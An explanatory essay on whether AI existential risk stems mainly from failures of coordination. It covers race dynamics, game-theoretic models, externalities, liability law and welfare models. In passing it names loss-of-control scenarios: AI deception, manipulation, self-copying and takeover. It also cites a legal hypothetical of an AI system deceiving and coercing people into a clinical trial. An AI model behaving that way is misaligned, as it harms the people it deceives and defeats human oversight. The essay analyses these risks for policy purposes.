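# Is AI Existential Risk Mainly a Coordination Problem?

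## What the question asks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The standard examples are a large asteroid strike, nuclear war, and engineered pandemics. Over the past two decades, a growing number of researchers have added advanced artificial intelligence to the list, and most of them have in mind one of two ways it could lead to disaster.

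Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody meant them to have, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The worry centres on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically useful kind of thinking. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities that could lead to loss of control, including deception, manipulation and the ability of a system to copy and improve itself without human help. In catastrophic misuse, a user asks for something like a new pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and the system does as asked. Nobody can measure how likely any of this is. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster on this scale, while median guesses for extinction tend to be near 5 percent.

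The people building the technology are worried too, which is unusual for an industry. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They are alarmed because the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. One signatory added that AI agents can already find and exploit flaws in real software, which without safeguards could enable large-scale cyberattacks. *Pacing the Frontier* also explains that developers keep building despite these fears because each company and each country is under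 intense pressure not to slow down alone. By September, the heads of four leading developers were calling for a slower pace, as Isaac (2026) reported for The New York Times in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

Perhaps the existential risk from AI comes mainly from a failure to cooperate. Or perhaps rivalry is secondary, because nobody knows how to make such powerful AI safe, even without rivals.

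### Alignment, externalities and coordination

*The simple picture on AI safety*, a short essay for newcomers, divides the problem into the engineering problem of building a safe superintelligence and the coordination problem of making sure that nobody builds an unsafe one first. It puts the coordination problem in the same category as getting the whole world to give up CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer.

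The engineering half is usually called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. One reader of the essay objected that this is not yet an engineering problem. The inventors of the aeroplane could define success as a heavier-than-air machine that stays off the ground for some minutes. Given a candidate for a safe superintelligence, the reader could reject some failures but would not recognise a success. The objection is serious because it is hard to set a timetable for solving a problem that nobody can state precisely. Alignment also leaves much of the misuse problem unsolved, because a system that faithfully carries out its user's intentions will do so for a terrorist unless its developer intended otherwise and made the system reliably follow that intention.

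An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake defect. Drivers who dislike a carmaker's safety record can buy from another company, but pedestrians can't choose which cars might hit them. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to bystanders because they bear little of the cost of that harm.

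In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly on its own but helps produce an outcome that all would gain by jointly avoiding. This differs from an externality, here meaning harm to outsiders, and either can occur without the other. A lone developer with no competitors could still risk everybody else's lives, while a price war hurts the firms in it but benefits their customers. A race is a competition in which being first is worth enough that parties give up safety for speed. It combines both problems when it pushes safety below what the public would want and below what the developers would choose if they could choose together.

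### Two games that call for different remedies

Two parties, A and B, can each hold back or race. They might be companies or states. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

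Now change one number, the prize for racing against a party that has held back, from 12 to 2.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a fable that game theorists trace to Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can desert the other and catch a hare alone. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to race if the other races. But in a stag hunt, each does best to hold back if the other holds back. The payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), whose own table makes sense only if B's payoff is read first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence would have this shape, because a state gains very little if it "wins" by provoking a war or building something it cannot control.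 Roussel and colleagues find that formal race models can yield either game, depending on how bad the parties think a loss of control would be.

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, A should hold back if the expected payoff of doing so is higher than the expected payoff of racing. In the stag hunt table, that means 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which holds whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma table, it means 10p > 12p + (1 − p), which no probability satisfies, so racing has the higher expected payoff however much A trusts B.

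Some stag hunts require more confidence in the other hunter. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and waiting for the stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter should then wait for the stag only if they are more than 75 percent sure that the partner will too. Adding hunters makes cooperation harder. Suppose that a single deserter ruins the hunt, and that a hunter has three partners, each independently 90 percent likely to stay. All three stay only about 73 percent of the time, so the hunter should go for the hare, even though everyone would rather have the stag.

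The remedy depends on the payoffs. Holzinger argues in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* that a prisoner's dilemma played once needs a binding contract and an outside power able to enforce it, because talking doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, an enforcer who took 3 points from each side that raced would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. Holzinger thinks communication should be enough in the stag hunt, which she calls an assurance game, because nobody gains by breaking the agreement once it is made.

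That seems too optimistic when survival is at stake. In the stag hunt table, a party that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. Like a sincere party, it has a motive to promise restraint, so a promise alone is weak evidence. Katzke and Futerman therefore look to verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Verification gives each side reason to believe the other without changing the payoffs.

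A repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, because parties that expect to meet again can punish cheating later, which lowers the gain from cheating now. But if AI progress is fast enough that one lead decides the outcome, there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

### What "mainly" can mean

Suppose a catastrophe requires both that nobody has worked out how to align a very capable system and that somebody builds one anyway. Removing either condition would prevent it. How much of the risk is due to each?

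The question has no answer. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) explained why, using the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar in the wall with the amount of brick tells us nothing about who contributed more. Krieger (2017) makes a related point, that the causes of health can't be made to add up to 100 percent. In the AI example, each of the two conditions accounts for all of the risk, so their shares add up to 200 percent.

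So a sensible claim about what the risk "mainly" is has to be about what to fix. The economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed a way to choose in *Growth Diagnostics*, written for governments of poor countries, which have limited political capital and long lists of recommended reforms. They advised looking for the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would do the most for growth, which need not be the most glaring distortion. For example, scrapping a very high tax on foreign borrowing will do next to nothing for growth if the economy lacks demand for investment.

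For AI, the binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would lower the risk most if the other obstacles stayed as they are. Two thought experiments can identify it. In the first, every developer and government can make agreements that hold, but no one knows more about alignment than they do today. In the second, everyone has a reliable alignment method, but the rivalry is as intense as ever. Much depends on whether the method carries an alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. If the tax is steep, a developer in a race may skip the method. Someone who expects the risk to fall a lot in the first case and only a little in the second thinks that it is mainly a coordination problem.

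If the risk depends on both obstacles, completely removing either one eliminates it, so that test can't show which matters more. Considering partial reductions is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is still unsolved when it is needed, and a 40 percent chance that somebody then goes ahead anyway. The risk is 20 percent, and halving either figure reduces it to 10 percent. The remaining question is which figure a given amount of money, talent and political effort could halve.

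Even that is too simple, because the obstacles interact. In the formula that Hausmann and colleagues use, the gain from easing one distortion includes its effects on all the others, and those effects can be large enough to make the reform a mistake. A pause agreed between rivals might give alignment research the time it needs, but a half-convincing alignment method might persuade cautious parties that racing had become safe.

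### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

In early September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky took questions from an invited group in an online chat. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, was extremely pessimistic. An anonymous participant asked whether the outlook was grim mainly because of technical difficulties or because of social and coordination ones.

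Yudkowsky replied, "Technical difficulties." He expected everybody to die even if the social situation improved vastly, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) three months to two years later. A handful of major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

A participant said the problem sounded like a coordination difficulty on the largest scale, since humanity couldn't agree not to build the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He concluded, "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

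The two hardly disagree about the facts, but they imagine different amounts of coordination. Unlimited coordination would eliminate the risk from AGI, since nobody would build it, but the amount that Yudkowsky thought achievable would barely reduce it. Anyone who runs the thought experiments has to say how much coordination they mean, and the achievable amount is the one that matters for deciding what to do.

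Another participant then summarized the threat by saying that the nearest competitor is at most N years behind the leader, where N is less than two, and that it takes longer than N years to get from being able to build an AGI to being able to build an aligned one. Research that shortens this work or agreements that lengthen N can reduce the threat. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he knew of no way to hold the next competitor back for more than a couple of years, and of no alignment method that would be ready in that time. Yet in the same chat he described a clear coordination problem, in which researchers use up a common resource, the years left before AGI, by publishing work that earns them status and higher pay. In a preface to the published transcript, he also relayed the researcher Andrew Critch's reminder that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because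 people who think it impossible will not try.

The present debate has four positions. The view from incentives is that developers take too much risk because they collect a large part of the gains and would bear only a small part of the harm. The view from technical difficulty, which Yudkowsky holds, is that nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, so even a perfectly cooperative world would be in grave danger if it built one. The view from beliefs is that developers race because they judge the danger to be small or their rivals to be worse, and so think racing is worth it. They would behave differently if they judged differently. The fourth view is that coordination would remain a problem after alignment was solved. Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, competition among the owners could lead humanity to an outcome that none of them chose.

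## The case from incentives: developers do not bear most of the risk they create

A company deciding whether to build something dangerous compares what it could gain with what it could lose, and it can't lose more than it owns. If the project might kill everyone, the company's own loss is a tiny part of the total. So even a well-run company that judges the danger accurately could go ahead with a project that almost everyone else would refuse.

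### A one percent risk

Suppose a project adds one percentage point to the probability of human extinction. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is 83 million expected deaths. At $1 million per life, the expected harm is $83 trillion. Suppose also that the company behind the project is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so it bears about 1/8,300 of the expected harm.

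These are round numbers, but changing them makes little difference. The probability multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. A trillion dollars is, if anything, low for a leading developer. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valuation would raise the expected loss to $17.5 billion.

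The value of a life is the shakiest assumption. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, notes that US agencies use about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. People in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so $1 million is a guess at a world average. But even at $100,000 per life, the harm is 830 times the company's loss. The two would be equal only if a life were worth about $120. (The sum leaves out the executives' own lives, which they presumably want to keep.)

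It also leaves out the benefits. Suppose success would bring the company $50 billion and the world as a whole $500 billion. The company then breaks even at an extinction risk of 5 percent, and the world at about one in 17,000. If the risk falls between those two figures, the project is worth the risk for the company but not for humanity.

More generally, let B be the total benefit of a project, H the total harm if disaster strikes, and p the probability of disaster. The project is worthwhile for the world if B > pH. A developer that gets a share b of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm will go ahead if bB > phH. It will therefore accept a risk up to b/h times the level at which the project stops being worthwhile for the world. In the example, b is 1/10 and h is 1/8,300, so the company will accept a risk up to 830 times that level.

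The argument from incentives holds even if developers don't collect most of the gains from AI. A developer that collected only 1 percent of them would still tolerate 83 times too much risk. This matters because AI companies create large benefits that they can't charge for, and people sometimes offer that as a reason to treat them leniently. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that governments can reward those benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes, which are better targeted than a subsidy that lets companies impose risks on strangers.

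The AI researcher David Krueger gave a more extreme example in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, in which someone could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Krueger wanted to say that he would refuse, but he thought that if such systems existed, humanity would probably die out very quickly. His conclusion depends on a great many people accepting the gamble, since the chance of extinction reaches one half only after nearly 700,000 independent gambles of this kind.

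Krueger is more convincing on when the temptation is greatest. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before anyone understands it well enough to trust it. During this stretch, which he calls the "ditch of danger", a company's interests are furthest from the public's.

### Costs that no market prices

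Companies often harm outsiders, and societies often cope. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller, a self-described lover of markets, explains why they would struggle to cope with the risk from AI. His first example is a noisy bakery, whose few neighbours know the baker and can strike a deal, perhaps for free bread. Smoke over a city affects too many people for a private deal, but city governments can measure it and have mostly cleaned it up in rich countries. Global pollution is harder to control because governments have to agree with one another. If the damage arrives decades later, politicians have little reason to act now. The worst case is when people also disagree about whether the pollution is harmful at all, and Miller thinks extinction risk from AI is like this.

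The baker's deal is an instance of the Coase theorem, which says that people can bargain their way out of an externality if property rights are secure and bargaining is cheap. In the example above, everyone on Earth could pay the company to drop its $50 billion project for about $6 each. They should gladly pay, since a 1 percent risk of death costs each of them $10,000 if a life is valued at $1 million. But nobody can collect $6 from each of 8.3 billion people, and anyone who did would encourage other companies to announce dangerous projects. A reader of Miller's essay also pointed out that an AI takeover could destroy the governments that enforce property rights.

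A government could act for its citizens, but Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. Even if the United States charged its developers for the entire risk to Americans, the charge would not cover the risk to the other 96 percent. Those people can't vote in American elections, and few of them own shares in the companies. They might not all vote for more caution, because poor people have more to gain from fast growth and may accept more danger to get it.

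Future generations can't be asked whether they accept the risk. Counting their lives makes extinction vastly worse, but the case for caution doesn't depend on this. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that the argument from future generations would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

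With most externalities, a company merely ignores the public's loss, but it has a reason to seek the public's loss of political freedom because it gains the power that the public loses. Krueger asks what would happen if the head of a leading AI company woke up a million times smarter, which is roughly the position a developer would be in if it had a superintelligence that obeyed only it. Power would become extremely concentrated.

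Developers also bear little of the national security risk they create. If a hostile state steals a model, the company loses some of its lead, but its country may face a better-armed enemy. Weil doubts that companies could keep out a determined state's hackers, even if the law made companies pay for the consequences. Harm can also occur without theft. For example, Meta might publish a model that Chinese developers learn from, and OpenAI might respond by rushing out a system that hurts people. Weil says no court would plausibly hold Meta liable, although its decision helped cause the harm.

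### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Published knowledge of how to make AI safe is close to a public good, and the lower risk of extinction benefits everyone whether they paid or not.

Suppose that a $2 billion research programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save 8.3 million lives in expectation, worth $8.3 trillion at the earlier value of $1 million per life. A company worth $1 trillion would save only $1 billion in expectation, which is less than the programme costs, so it won't fund the programme. Each of its rivals can make the same calculation and wait for somebody else to pay.

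Companies pay for some alignment research because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. The shortage should be worst in work that doesn't make any product more attractive, such as checking whether a system that appears safe really is. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it implies that a developer can pay a known price for an aligned system, when much of the expense is in finding out whether the system is aligned.

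Jones roughly estimates that society should spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the extinction risk from AI. He gets this figure by multiplying three numbers, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180. The first is the effectiveness of spending, and he assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level. The second is the risk itself, which he assumes is 1 percent. The third is the value of an American's remaining life, which is about 180 times a year's consumption.

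Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year when he gave no weight to future generations, and 18.4 percent when he counted as many future people as are alive today. But in a third of the simulations that gave no weight to future generations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The ranges he chose for his assumptions are mostly guesses, so the averages are less reliable than the general pattern that a large risk justifies a lot of safety spending only if the spending works. Correcting companies' incentives does not provide a way to make it work.

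### Why lawsuits leave a gap

The textbook remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. A carbon tax can do this because people can measure emissions and estimate the damage from each tonne. Weil thinks lawsuits would work better for AI, because nobody can say how much danger a particular training run adds, but the victims of an accident could often trace it to a particular system and its developer.

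A developer may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. In Shavell's model, spending x on care reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). If the loss is L, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer with only y minimises x + p(x)y instead.

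Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds a system that might do $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that cuts the probability of that damage by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society but only $10 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it is worth. If the precaution costs $20 billion, the company will skip it. The company may also build things it shouldn't build at all, like the electric utility in Shavell's example, which has $100 million and builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

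After extinction, nobody would be left to sue or compensate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore considers penalising developers for deploying an unsafe system without waiting for a catastrophe. The penalty could be backed by money that the developer deposits in advance. In the paper's model, a larger penalty raises the benefit that a developer must expect from an AI system for deployment to be worthwhile. A regulator would still have to recognise that the system was unsafe before it caused extinction.

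Weil proposes making companies pay punitive damages for near misses, because they could never pay for an actual catastrophe. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system deceives and coerces people into taking part. One hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each victim should receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

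This would require big changes to American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. Even ordinary damages generally require proof of carelessness, and Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that current law doesn't count declining to build the system as a precaution the company should have taken. He would like courts or legislatures to apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. As he points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

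The awards may also have to be larger than a company can pay. Weil's stated goal for the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. A $2 billion award achieves this only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion. For the project with a 1 percent chance of extinction, even a lawsuit certain to succeed would have to yield $83 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for an extinction risk above about one in 8,300. The threat of bankruptcy would still deter it, but only in proportion to the chance of a near miss that reached court.

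Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few near misses. Developers could also respond by preventing small, embarrassing failures while doing little about large ones, so he wants damages to depend on how closely the two kinds are linked. A judgment from an American court may also have little influence on a developer in another country, or on a government that has taken over its AI industry.

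He would add compulsory insurance, with more cover required for systems with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer has to convince a cautious insurer before proceeding. In Shavell's analysis, compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful their customers are, but to no care if they can't, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium doesn't reward precautions. An insurer would have to judge whether a new AI system was safe, which is a large part of what alignment researchers don't yet know how to do.

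### What a planner would accept

To judge whether developers take too much risk, a useful benchmark is an imaginary planner who weighs everyone's interests when deciding whether to use the technology. Jones (2023) worked out what such a planner would choose in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. The planner should keep using AI as long as the year's growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the planner stops once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

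How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. At γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. These results depend heavily on the assumed annual risk. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts the AI, even at γ = 1.

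Jones's second model involves a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits permanently. The table shows the largest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The numbers in the last column are small because even unlimited wealth adds little to welfare at γ = 2. If welfare today is 6, it can never exceed 7, however much people consume. A planner whose only alternative was no growth would accept up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get there. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

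Longer lives don't lose their appeal in the same way. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the planner would accept a risk above 25 percent even at γ = 3. Caring more about the future can raise this further, because future people would enjoy the longer lives too. If the planner barely discounts the future, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent.

That is a reason to be suspicious of the setup. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and he acknowledges that many people disagree. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a choice of how long to pause, and his corrected code shows that pausing is sometimes best.

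Still, in the $83 trillion example, Jones's planner would accept a 1 percent risk of extinction at γ = 2 or 3 if the project would permanently raise growth to 10 percent. A very large expected death toll therefore doesn't by itself show that a project should stop. But the planner would insist on every precaution worth its cost to the world, including some that the company would skip. Halving the 1 percent risk is worth $5 billion to the company and more than $41 trillion to the world. A company that refused to spend $10 billion to halve it would be taking far too much risk, even on a project that the planner would approve.

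### Too much risk or a large risk?

None of this shows that the danger is large. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected toll would be about eight people, and the developer would still bear only one part in 8,300 of the harm. Evidence about the size of the risk has to come from elsewhere. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if companies and governments adopt cost-effective safety measures. These judgments concern catastrophes in general, not extinction, but they suggest that sensible precautions would leave a good deal of risk.

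Cooperation among developers wouldn't remove the externality. Miller suggests letting AI companies collude, which might slow development because cartels tend to restrict output. But the cartel would set its pace for profit, and each member would be tempted to move faster than agreed. An authority that represents the people at risk would have better reasons to slow development, and since most of those people live outside any one country, creating it is a coordination problem among governments.

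Weil regards the externality as the core policy problem of frontier AI but calls alignment primarily a technical problem. The two views are compatible because a developer that had to pay for all the risk it created would spend more on safety research and build more slowly, but if the research failed, it would have to decide not to build.

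## How racing can make cautious parties take risks

The company in the last section took too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm. Rivalry can lead a developer to do the same even when it would bear the harm itself. The developer may regard a disaster as the worst thing that could happen to it and still cut back on safety, because otherwise a rival would win. Economists and philosophers have built several models of how this happens. The models differ on some basic questions, such as whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and whether people take more care when the possible disaster is worse.

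### Two teams and a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, and it equals the probability that things go well. If the winner chose s = 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance that its AI works and a 30 percent chance of a disaster for everybody.

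A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds one that works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To see how much safety the leader can afford, consider the laggard's choice. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. So the laggard will overtake if

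s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, its lead Δ divided by the enmity e, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the lead is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such low levels of safety gradually, with each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

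At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain from an agreement to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree. So in this model, two teams that know who is ahead have a coordination problem only if the laggard would rather see its rival succeed than a disaster happen.

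### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table uses their formulas, with capabilities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
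| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row. The pattern can reverse if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

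Knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are completely safe if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but have a 42 percent chance of disaster if they know everyone's. If a team without this information cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one percent risk of disaster. That produces an expected loss of 0.005, so the cut isn't worth making. If the teams can instead see that the gap between their capabilities is 0.2, the laggard knows exactly how large a cut would win the race, and the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. If they see a gap above 0.5, the leader stays completely safe, as it would have without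 the information.

This result may count against openness as a way to calm a race, but only openness about capabilities. The teams in the model have no agreement to keep, so the result doesn't cover verification, which would show whether a rival is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can also do harm, by making it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

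In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They similarly find that when the same total is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed. Below a critical number of firms, each expects to benefit if it achieves AGI. Above that number, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

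One firm can do more to slow the race in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader that raises its safety above Δ/e loses to the laggard. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The model also implies that AI companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

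### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, extends Dziuda's reasoning. It concludes that two rational players may race to deploy AGI no matter how bad the possible disaster is.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of working, in which case it is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other player. There is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 2,000. A player that deploys first expects 90 − 200 − 10 = −120, while a player that lets its rival deploy first expects −200. Both are large expected losses, but deploying first is better by 80.

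Now make the disaster ten times worse. Deploying first is worth −1,920 and letting the rival do it is worth −2,000, so deploying is still better by 80. More generally, let π be the probability that the AGI works, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a disaster to each player. Deploying first is better if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving πV > I.

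In the first version of the example, a player will deploy for any prize above about 11, but it expects to come out ahead only if the prize is above about 233. The paper calls the range in between, where a player deploys despite expecting to lose, the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse raises the top of the range to about 2,233, so a greater danger widens the region. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to start one.

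All of this depends on the assumption in the paper's equations that if one player waits, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does and nothing changes. Waiting is then worth −200q, and deploying is better only if q is above 60 percent. For the disaster with a loss of 20,000, deploying is better only if q is above 96 percent. The worse the disaster, the smaller the chance of the rival holding back needs to be for waiting to be worthwhile. The severity of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the choice only if the rival is certain to deploy.

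The rival might also deploy later, after more safety research. The paper assumes that safety improves with research time, but it compares leading and following at the same moment. If waiting gave the rival time to raise its chance of success from 90 to 95 percent, waiting would be worth −100, which is better than the −120 from deploying now.

Changing the assumption can also make the race worse. If a player thinks its rival's system has only an 80 percent chance of working, waiting is worth −400, and deploying first is better by 280 instead of 80. The paper calls the extra 200 a "saviour premium", which grows with the size of the disaster. Two players who each believe they are the more careful one will both hurry, and will hurry more if they learn the danger is greater than they thought.

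*Strategic Preemption* also discusses a RAND Corporation model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint by both sides is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The paper argues that this result is the opposite of its own because the RAND model describes players deciding whether to start a race, while its own describes a race already under way. That explains the difference, but a race under way can slow down. The paper also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But a pause that each side expected the other to keep would lower q, and in the first version of the example, lowering q below 60 percent would be enough. The paper predicts that a frightening but limited accident would have little effect, but such an accident could also lower q if each side thought it had scared the other.

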